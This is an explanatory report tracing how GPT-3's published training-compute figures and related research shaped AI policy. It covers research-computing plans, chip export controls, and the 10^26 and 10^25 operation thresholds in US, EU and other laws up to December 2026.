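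Lohn and Musser showed that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. On that trend, a single model would have cost more than the annual output of the US economy by June 2026, and falling chip prices would have postponed that date by less than a year. The trend did break, but they underestimated how much compute could still grow below that limit. They expected future progress to rely much more on better algorithms than on larger training runs, and they advised policymakers to put more of their effort into attracting talent.

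### The rumour of 100 trillion parameters

Parameter forecasts did much worse than compute forecasts. In the June 2020 post, Li observed that language models were growing at least tenfold a year, from 355 million parameters in 2018 to GPT-3's 175 billion. Li also cited a Hacker News comment that the human brain has over 100 trillion synapses, almost 600 times as many as GPT-3 had parameters. Microsoft had compared parameters to synapses in its announcement two weeks earlier. At tenfold growth a year, a model would have had as many parameters as the brain has synapses by early 2023.

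In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. Cerebras was then promoting a system that it said could handle models with 120 trillion parameters, so Feldman had a reason to talk about models of that size. By the end of 2022, people were sharing charts on social media with a small dot for GPT-3 and an enormous circle for GPT-4. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman about such a chart in January 2023, he dismissed it as nonsense. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later without disclosing its size.

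Lohn and Musser estimated what it would take to train models much larger than GPT-3, though they presented these models as milestones rather than as OpenAI's plans. For their calculation, they defined GPT-4 as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters, which would have cost about $200 million to train. A 100-trillion-parameter model would have needed 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost more than $2 billion. At the chip speed they used, that is about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. No model in Epoch AI's data reached a quarter of that until Grok-3, nearly two years after GPT-4, so it is very unlikely that GPT-4 was a dense model with the rumoured 100 trillion parameters. A sparse model could have had many more parameters for the same compute, but nothing OpenAI published pointed to one with 100 trillion.

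Model sizes had stopped growing tenfold a year. In the year and a half after GPT-3, the only major increases that Lohn and Musser found were Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion. At Li's rate, the largest model would have had more than five trillion parameters by then.

### Chinchilla

In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, explained why larger models had been a poor use of compute. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens to find which combination of size and data gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

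In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference between the two results to the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how long it trained, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could have been.

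To test the new advice, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute by the rule of six (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects | 60% | 67.5% |

Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks, although the latter had more than seven times as many parameters. Because Chinchilla was smaller than all of them, it took less compute to run.

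In 2020, Li noticed that GPT-3 had only 1.7 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 6.7 for GPT-2, and wondered whether the model was memorising its data. Chinchilla later suggested instead that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it had processed. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

After Chinchilla, outsiders could no longer assume that a larger model was a better one. They could still compare models by the number of operations used to train them, but that number alone did not predict quality either, since Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher with roughly the same compute.

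The new ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter also made the rumour about GPT-4 far less plausible. Lohn and Musser's estimate for a 100-trillion-parameter model used OpenAI's 2020 formulas and implied only about 700 billion training tokens. At the new ratio, the model would need 2,000 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, about 2,400 times the compute of Grok 4.

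## How did the figures reach policymakers between 2020 and 2022?

By January 2023, a task force advising the US government was using GPT-3 as a unit for planning a national computing system. Most other links between the 2020 figures and the policy documents of the next two years are weaker. If a policy document cites a figure, its writers knew the figure, but it may not have changed their minds. If the document shares an author with the paper that reported the figure, its writers probably knew it. Timing alone proves very little, because researchers and officials were discussing computing power before GPT-3.

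### Access to computing power

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, October 2020) argued that a "compute divide" was pushing most universities out of AI research. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated 2012 as a turning point because a program trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest that year, and GPUs suddenly became valuable for AI research. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers firms and universities would have published at AI conferences without that change. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than estimated, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

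The evidence that computing power caused the shift is less direct. Ahmed and Wahed inferred this from the words in the papers, which suggested that large firms published more on deep learning, a method that needs a lot of compute. The same firms had data that universities lacked, and had hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the gap only partly to compute.

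The trend the paper measured began eight years before GPT-3, so its argument did not depend on that model. To show how expensive research had become, the paper cited OpenAI's 2018 post on training compute and an estimate that AlphaGo Zero had cost $35 million to train.

Ahmed and Wahed suggested that governments might need to provide a "national research cloud", and noted that computer scientists had already called for one. John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had proposed it in March 2020. That month the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, recommended a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared system that would offer researchers computing power, data and training. Members of Congress introduced a bill for the task force in early June, about a week after the GPT-3 paper, and the bill became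 part of a law that took effect in January 2021. Ahmed and Wahed published too late to inspire the bill, and the GPT-3 paper almost certainly did too.

The NAIRR Task Force (2022) made a similar argument in its interim report that May, writing that some subfields of AI had become so demanding that only the very largest companies could take part, and that talent was leaving universities for a few corporations. The White House's *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022) used the phrase "growing resource divide". This sounds like Ahmed and Wahed's "compute divide", a term other researchers had picked up by then. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of cheaper ways to train models, summarises Ahmed and Wahed's study and repeats the term.

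However, the resemblance is not evidence of influence. None of the 55 notes in the NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), cites Ahmed and Wahed. For its claim about the divide, the task force cited the NSCAI's final report of March 2021. The commission was mainly concerned with international rivalry. In its *Final Report Executive Summary*, it called for much more spending on AI so that the United States could win a technological competition and protect its security.

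The link to Stanford is better documented. Fei-Fei Li, who had helped to propose the research cloud, was one of the task force's 12 members and co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022) said that a large majority of the interim recommendations closely matched the institute's own white paper. The institute had an interest in claiming credit, but Li's membership of the task force is on record. The access argument therefore reached the government through people who had been making it before GPT-3 appeared.

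### GPT-3 as a unit of capacity

The task force's final report mentions GPT-3 in its plan for how much computing power to buy. The NAIRR would begin with 48 to 60 million hours a year on computers with four GPUs each, enough to give 50,000 researchers about 1,000 hours apiece. Alternatively, it could serve 25,000 researchers and let up to 40 teams a year work on a problem as large as GPT-3. The full system would have three times the capacity, enough for 75,000 researchers and 120 such teams.

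These totals imply that the task force allowed 2.3 to 3.5 million GPU-hours for each team working on a GPT-3-sized problem. The 25,000 researchers would use 25 million computer-hours, leaving 23 to 35 million for the 40 teams, and each computer had four GPUs. GPT-3's final training run needed about 3.55 million GPU-hours on OpenAI's V100s, at the speed OpenAI measured. On the newer A100, at the speed Narayanan and colleagues measured, the same run would take about 0.84 million. Each team's allowance was therefore close to what the original run needed on V100s, or enough for roughly three or four runs on A100s.

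The task force based its request of $2.6 billion over six years mainly on what existing research computers cost and how many people used them, rather than on GPT-3. One government agency served about 19,000 users, and meeting their demand in full from 2016 to 2021 would have cost more than $1 billion, or about $53 million per 1,000 users. The task force then assumed that AI research would keep growing quickly.

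In a box on the cost of large models, the task force wrote in its final report that GPT-3 "broke barriers at 175 billion parameters", but gave no cost for training it. The estimates in the box go up only to $1.6 million for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and come from a paper published in April 2020, a month before GPT-3. Where the task force used GPT-3 as a benchmark for capacity, it cited OpenAI's product page, not the GPT-3 paper. The report therefore refers explicitly to GPT-3, but is weak evidence that the task force had studied OpenAI's count of operations.

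The box also shows how parameter counts could mislead officials. According to the box, Google "followed suit" in 2021 with a model of 1.6 trillion parameters. That was the Switch Transformer, a sparse model that used only about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute.

The task force also wanted the first version of the system to include, if possible, a machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters. This left the amount of computing almost entirely open. A dense model of that size would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3. At the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind recommended in 2022, it would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 67 times as much. Fifty million hours on computers with four A100s, running at the speed Narayanan and colleagues measured, would provide about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so a single model trained this way could have used up the whole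 system for more than a year.

The training total from the GPT-3 paper reached the task force's advisers through a chain of citations. In June 2022 Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, commented on the interim report. They named GPT-3 among the ready-made models that academics were starting to build on, and they cited Lohn and Musser's study of training costs. Lohn and Musser had linked to Li's post on the price of training GPT-3, which started from OpenAI's total.

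This is the clearest link between OpenAI's appendix and a government body, but the link is only a submission, and there is no evidence that it changed the plan. In it, Lohn and Musser advised that the NAIRR should not treat computing power alone as the main way to support researchers, and should also teach them to work with modern algorithms and manage the machines.

### What should laboratories and governments record?

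A month before the GPT-3 paper appeared, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) asked AI laboratories to measure their use of computing power much more carefully. Ten of its 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and five of them also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper: Amanda Askell, Jack Clark, Ariel Herbert-Voss, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry.

The 2020 report "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" was mainly concerned that outsiders could not check what AI companies said about themselves. It recommended that at least one laboratory account in great detail for as much as it could of the computing power used in a single project. Laboratories had no standard way to do this. Training a model on several kinds of chip could complicate the measurement, as could starting from an existing model that had already used a great deal of compute. Laboratories also mixed number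 formats, and a simple count of operations treats an 8-bit operation and a 64-bit operation as equal, although the second needs more hardware.

Brundage and colleagues thought such accounts could help an auditor find undisclosed work. If a company owned far more computing power than it had reported using on the audited project, the auditor could ask what the rest was used for. They did not propose a level of compute at which a model should count as dangerous. They also opposed requiring every developer to report in such detail, and left open who should see the results, since companies had trade secrets to protect and government laboratories had security concerns.

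Brundage and colleagues were also interested in cloud companies. Even large AI laboratories relied mostly on rented machines, so a few providers could influence a large part of the field. These providers already checked who their customers were and banned some uses, and Brundage and colleagues suggested extending such checks to the misuse of AI. They published this early version of compute governance before anyone outside OpenAI could have read GPT-3's figures.

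The GPT-3 paper only partly met the request for detailed accounts, since it left out experiments and abandoned runs. The shared authors still suggest a common origin. Brundage and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2018 work on counting operations, and the GPT-3 paper's appendix counted them for OpenAI's own model.

Brundage and colleagues also asked governments to fund much more computing power for academics, partly so that academics could repeat a company's work and check how much compute it needed. They cited Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li's research cloud as one of several earlier proposals for such support.

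In August 2021 a further proposal came from Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, another AI company. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) argued that governments should track AI continuously, much as they track inflation or road traffic. Compute was one item on a long list that included bias in facial recognition, scores on standard tests and the use of AI in different industries.

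For compute, they suggested that officials read research papers and estimate the number of operations behind each advance, as OpenAI had done in its 2018 post. Officials could also estimate what large projects cost. If some kinds of research became 10 to 100 times more expensive, governments could ensure that a few publicly funded researchers could still work at that scale. By watching where companies used large amounts of compute, governments might also learn early who was likely to build highly capable systems.

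This last suggestion comes closest to the compute thresholds that lawmakers later adopted. To support it, Whittlestone and Clark cited Kaplan and colleagues for a "direct relationship" between the computing power used to develop language models and the models' potential to do good or harm. Kaplan and colleagues had linked compute only to better prediction of text, so Whittlestone and Clark inferred effects on society directly from prediction error.

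The citation is still explicit evidence that OpenAI's published work from 2020 influenced a policy proposal, but it concerns the scaling law rather than GPT-3's figures. Whittlestone and Clark did not cite the GPT-3 paper, although Clark had helped write it.

Their plan also depended on companies continuing to publish. They said governments should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information, so officials would have had little to monitor once the papers stopped giving details. By contrast, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for laws requiring developers to report their capabilities and hardware stocks.

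### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The new limits on chips applied to speed and to the connections between chips, and did not mention parameters or the total operations used to train a model. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that met two conditions:

- its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800
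- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more

Multiplying by the number of bits puts different number formats on a common scale. For example, the V100's 16-bit peak of 125 trillion operations per second gives a score of 2,000.

| Nvidia chip | Speed × bits | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 300 | No |
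| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No |

The chip that trained GPT-3 was well below both limits. Officials had evidently set the limits to cover the A100, the leading training chip of the time. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

The Commerce Department also restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers above 100 petaflop/s in the 64-bit format or 200 in the 32-bit format, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. The 10,000 GPUs in the machine that Microsoft built for OpenAI would have fallen below this limit as well, with a combined peak of about 80 petaflop/s in the 64-bit format and 160 in the 32-bit format.

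The choice of measures suggests that officials had AI training in mind. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, so slow links delay training. The speed formula also fully counts calculations in the short number formats that AI uses. But anyone who knew the chip market in 2022 could have chosen these measures without reading the GPT-3 paper.

The Commerce Department gave mainly military reasons. It said China could use the chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, make faster and more accurate military decisions, and improve autonomous weapons. It also cited human rights abuses, but its announcement did not cite GPT-3 as a reason. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

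The United States had limited exports of computing power for decades before the 2022 controls. In the 1990s its export rules classified computers by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on its export restriction list because of suspected work on nuclear weapons, and in April 2021 it added seven more. Given this history, the timing of the 2022 controls is very weak evidence that GPT-3 influenced them.

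The one personal connection is Saif Khan, who worked at the White House National Security Council after working at CSET, the Georgetown centre that later published Lohn and Musser's study. At CSET he had co-written the report by Brundage and colleagues and, in April 2020, a guide to AI chips. At least one official therefore probably knew the research on training compute well. However, before OpenAI published GPT-3's figures, Khan had already argued that chips mattered to AI.

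### Was 2020 the starting point?

Compute was already a policy subject in 2018. In March, Tim Hwang published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that hardware influences who can build and use AI, and that governments could therefore influence the technology through the supply of chips. OpenAI published its post on the growth of training compute in May.

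All three of the main research papers here cite that post or later OpenAI work based on it: Ahmed and Wahed on unequal access, Brundage and colleagues on measurement, and Whittlestone and Clark on monitoring. OpenAI's 2018 figures seem to have influenced people writing about compute and policy in these years more than its GPT-3 figures did.

Reports from other governments are hard to use as evidence because they appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a plan for assessing national AI computing capacity in February 2023. A review for the British government followed in March and recommended buying at least 3,000 advanced AI chips for researchers. Both show that the argument about access had spread well beyond the United States, but by then any government might have wanted more computing power because of ChatGPT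 alone.

GPT-3 was a well-known example in these discussions, and the NAIRR task force used it to describe how much computing researchers might need. Without it, the task force would probably have chosen another large model as its unit of measure and asked for much the same budget. The chip controls would very likely have gone ahead too, since their military purpose and their main measure, speed, predated GPT-3.

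## How were the lines at 10^26 and 10^25 operations chosen?

Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Whittlestone and Clark had said how much training compute should trigger legal duties. Proposals with specific numbers appeared in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and within nine months the US government had set a threshold of 10^26 operations and European Union negotiators had agreed on 10^25.

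### The first proposals

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), published the month GPT-4 came out, described how governments could enforce a rule on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of its part of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the saved copies against the developer's training records. The rule would apply to runs above H operations, but Shavit did not specify a value for H. Shavit wrote that officials should choose it based on the capabilities such a run would produce, but scaling laws could not yet predict those reliably.

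Shavit calculated how much inspection would be needed to enforce limits at different levels. A larger run occupies more chips or takes longer, so a random inspection is more likely to find evidence of it. Shavit's table of examples starts with GPT-3, using OpenAI's total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and assumes Nvidia H100s running at 10^15 FLOP/s. In a world with ten million such chips, inspectors would need to check about 2.4 million a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of GPT-3's size within a month. They would need to check 77,000 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP, and only 6,000 for one slightly above 10^26. Allowing for faster chips, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could police runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

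On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman answered that a compute threshold would be the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, and that it would have to change as algorithms improved. He did not give a number, and he preferred to define the models by what they could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

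Jason Matheny, president of the American research organisation RAND, did give Congress a number, and it changed between hearings. On 8 March, Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, suggested tracking where AI hardware went and what its owners used it for, without proposing a threshold. On 19 April, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report three things:

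- clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips
- training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations"
- models with more than 100 billion parameters

On 22 June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the list but changed the threshold for training runs to 10^26 operations.

Matheny's June figure was probably his April one in a simpler unit, rounded to a power of ten, though he did not explain either. The April figure, 10^27 bit operations, presumably multiplies each operation by the number of bits in its format, as the Commerce Department had done for chip speeds in its October 2022 export rules. On that reading, it equals 6.25 × 10^25 operations in a 16-bit format, or 1.25 × 10^26 in an 8-bit format.

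Matheny offered his three thresholds as examples, and they corresponded to different scales of training. GPT-3 had already passed the threshold of 100 billion parameters in 2020, and the machine Microsoft built for OpenAI had ten times as many chips as his limit of 1,000. But training GPT-3 took less than 1/300 of 10^26 operations. Even 1,000 H100s, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations.

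### Why 10^26?

The fullest argument for the number is in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published in July 2023 and revised that November. Its 24 authors included Shavit, Whittlestone and Brundage, as well as employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They discussed licences for frontier models, which they defined as broadly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety.

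A regulator would need to identify potentially dangerous models before their developers trained them, and Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to do so. One simple option was to treat any broadly capable model trained with more than a certain amount of compute as potentially dangerous, and they gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. They thought that no existing model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities but that the next generation might, which fits a threshold somewhat above the largest models of the time.

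Anderljung and colleagues also suggested exempting models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations from the rules. They estimated that a training run of this size would cost about $100 million or more in compute alone. Small companies and universities could therefore be sure the rules would not apply to them, and any developer above the threshold could probably afford to comply.

They made no definite recommendation, partly because better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with less compute. They suggested that a formula could lower the threshold over time, much as some sums of money in American law rise with inflation. Another option was to regulate only models likely to be more capable than the best ones that had already proved safe. They also worried that someone could take a freely available model from just below the threshold and train it further, so they suggested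 minimal rules on releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

The paper's revision came out after the US government had adopted 10^26, so Matheny's June testimony is better evidence of when the number entered the debate. Neither Matheny nor Anderljung and colleagues presented 10^26 as the point at which models become dangerous.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had proposed in April. Companies had to tell the government about their work on the largest models, how they protected them from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order set three thresholds:

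- 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second

These interim figures would apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. The order gives no explanation for any of them. Its definition of the models at issue also includes "at least tens of billions of parameters", which reflects the older habit of judging models by their size.

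OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but Belfield put it at 2 × 10^25 FLOP in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues likewise describe 10^26 as roughly five times GPT-4's compute in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. In April 2024, five months after the order, Lennart Heim wrote in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that he knew of no public model that had reached 10^26 FLOP.

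The general threshold was therefore aimed at near-future models. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured, leading developers would have reached 10^26 FLOP about a year after GPT-4 came out. The first model to reach it was Grok-3, in February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4.

The number most likely reached the White House through RAND. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny to demand an account of RAND's part in the order. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the compute thresholds. He also wrote that the order included all six recommendations in Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, a RAND official's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, about six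 weeks before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson had described RAND's role more modestly, saying it had given initial recommendations for some provisions.

Cruz was attacking the order, which he linked to censorship and the interests of large AI companies, and he did not claim to know who had chosen 10^26. But Matheny had proposed the same figure four months before Biden signed the order, and had acknowledged that RAND helped draft it. The number therefore quite likely came from RAND, although another adviser could have suggested the same figure.

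The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. Pistillo and colleagues argue that specialised fields may need lower thresholds because models there can be useful, or dangerous, with far less compute. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took very little compute compared with leading language models. In April 2024 Heim counted one model that appeared to exceed the biological threshold. GPT-3 had used about three times as much compute as that threshold, but it would not have been covered because it learned from ordinary text.

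### How large a cluster?

Comparing the cluster threshold with OpenAI's supercomputer of 2020 depends on the type of chip and the number format. With 10,000 V100s at their 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, the machine's theoretical speed was:

10,000 × (125 × 10^12) = 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP/s

This is one-eightieth of the order's threshold of 10^20. Reaching the threshold would have taken 800,000 V100s, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. H100s process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so about 50,000 would have been enough in that format. xAI's Memphis cluster of 100,000 H100s was therefore close to the threshold with 16-bit numbers and at about twice the threshold with 8-bit numbers.

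The thresholds for clusters and general models fit together better than Matheny's examples did. A cluster at 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. At 40% utilisation it would take 29 days, so anyone with a cluster just above the threshold could train a reportable model in about a month.

### The end of the order

The order lasted less than 15 months. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make cloud companies identify foreign customers who trained large models, and in September it proposed another to put the reporting duties into effect. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, and a further order called for a review of the actions taken under it. By then the 10^26 figure had appeared in state bills, and some later state laws adopted it.

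Trump returned to the idea of early government access to models in June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). He signed an order that encourages developers to voluntarily give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

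### Europe's 10^25

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, focused on how people used AI systems and had no compute threshold. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of all foundation models, meaning models that others can adapt to many tasks. It adopted that position in June 2023. That autumn, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states considered tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models.

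The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Developers of all general-purpose models would have some duties, and developers of models with "systemic risk" would have more, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk. This threshold let the negotiators limit the heavier duties to a few developers, while three large member states wanted no binding duties for general-purpose models.

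The European Commission gave its reason for the threshold in questions and answers published after the deal. It said the threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well enough. Google had announced Gemini two days before the deal. Epoch AI later estimated that training Gemini Ultra, the largest version, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold and half the American one.

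The US order was less than six weeks old when the Europeans agreed on their threshold, so they could easily have borrowed the idea of counting operations from it, but they set their number ten times lower. The best explanation is that Biden wanted to learn about models larger than any that existed, while the European negotiators wanted the largest existing models to face additional duties. The British government also included existing models when it defined frontier AI for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its definition covered models that at least matched the most advanced ones of the day, and it acknowledged that these included the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

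The European threshold was also more sensitive to errors in the estimates. If GPT-4 had used half as much compute as outsiders thought, it would have been right at 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI could have argued that the threshold didn't cover it, even though the Commission expected it to. An error of the same size would still have left GPT-4 far below 10^26.

The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as technology develops, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Heim thought the mention of hardware was misplaced. Better chips make 10^25 operations cheaper but, unlike better algorithms, do not change what a developer can achieve with them.

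### What the thresholds meant in dollars

Jack Clark of Anthropic converted both general thresholds into money soon after the EU agreed on its law. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed H100s working with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, for $2 an hour. Each chip would then perform 8 × 10^14 operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^14 × 3,600) = 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × $2 = $69.4 million

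Clark added 50% for bugs and other problems, which brought the cost to about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25. With the older A100 at $0.80 an hour and 60% utilisation, Clark's estimate for 10^26 was $119 million before adding the 50%, and about $178 million after. With 16-bit numbers, the cost of 10^26 operations on H100s would double to $208 million at the same utilisation.

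The $104 million figure is close to the roughly $100 million that Anderljung and colleagues gave for 10^26 operations, though both depend on prices at the time. On Clark's assumptions, without the 50% allowance, GPT-3's training run would have cost about $218,000, compared with the $4.6 million Li estimated in 2020. As computing gets cheaper, so does reaching any threshold set in operations, so a number that exempted all but the richest companies in 2023 will not do so indefinitely.

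Clark expected the difference between $10 million and $100 million to matter a lot. Probably very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. Clark guessed that the French company Mistral was one of these, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate more companies than it had anticipated.

### How far were the thresholds from GPT-3?

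GPT-3 took about a third of 10^24 FLOP to train. The table compares the thresholds with its published total and with the outside estimate for GPT-4, and gives the cost on Clark's main assumptions:

| Threshold (operations) | Where it applied | Compared with GPT-3 | Compared with GPT-4 (estimate) | Cost on Clark's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | US, biological models | 0.32 times | 0.005 times | $0.1 million |
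| 10^25 | EU, general-purpose models | 32 times | 0.5 times | $10.4 million |
| 10^26 | US, all models | 318 times | 5 times | $104 million |

The machine that Microsoft built for OpenAI could not realistically have reached 10^26 operations. At the 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip that OpenAI measured when training GPT-3, 10,000 V100s would have needed about 15 months to perform 10^25 operations and almost 13 years to perform 10^26.

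The reasoning of 2023 would have given much lower thresholds if applied to the models of 2020. An official who wanted to cover only models larger than GPT-3, and rounded up to the next power of ten, would have chosen 10^24, while one who wanted to include GPT-3, as the Europeans wanted to include GPT-4, would have chosen 10^23. Both are a hundredth of the corresponding thresholds adopted in 2023, because GPT-4 had used roughly 64 times as much compute as GPT-3. The thresholds therefore depended on the models of 2023 and on whether officials wanted to cover them.

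The publications of 2020 supplied a reference point and part of the argument for compute thresholds. Shavit took GPT-3's total training operations from the model's paper, by Brown and colleagues. Anderljung and colleagues supported their case for a threshold with Kaplan and colleagues' graph of the scaling law. Pistillo and colleagues used GPT-3 to illustrate how capabilities might appear suddenly. Its smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The GPT-3 paper also helped make total operations a familiar measure, although OpenAI had been counting them since 2018.

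OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute to three digits in an appendix, where a regulator could have looked it up. OpenAI and Google published no such totals for GPT-4 and Gemini, so anyone placing a threshold above or below those models had to rely on outside estimates or on what the companies would disclose privately.

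## What do the laws count, and which models do they reach?

A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations must normally meet the European Union's strictest duties for general-purpose AI. The same model would fall well below the thresholds in California and South Korea, which are both 10^26. The thresholds are also hard to compare because the laws define training differently, so the same model can have quite different totals under two laws.

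### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Line (operations) | Revenue or cost test | Fine-tuning and special cases | Who may change the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | 10^26 | Over $100 million in training compute | Fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 or more made a new covered model | A state agency from 2027, but not the $100 million | Vetoed, September 2024 |
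| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes count | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, after amendment | The 2025 bill also covered distilled models costing over $5 million | Legislature | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
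| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None | Synthetic data and fine-tuning count; separate rule for modified models | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | None | Model must also generate language, images or video | European Commission | Indicative, not binding |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | None | Model must also use leading technology and pose broad risks | Government, by decree | In force since January 2026 |
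| US export rule on model weights | 10^26 | None | Published weights exempt | Commerce Department | Rescinded, May 2025 |

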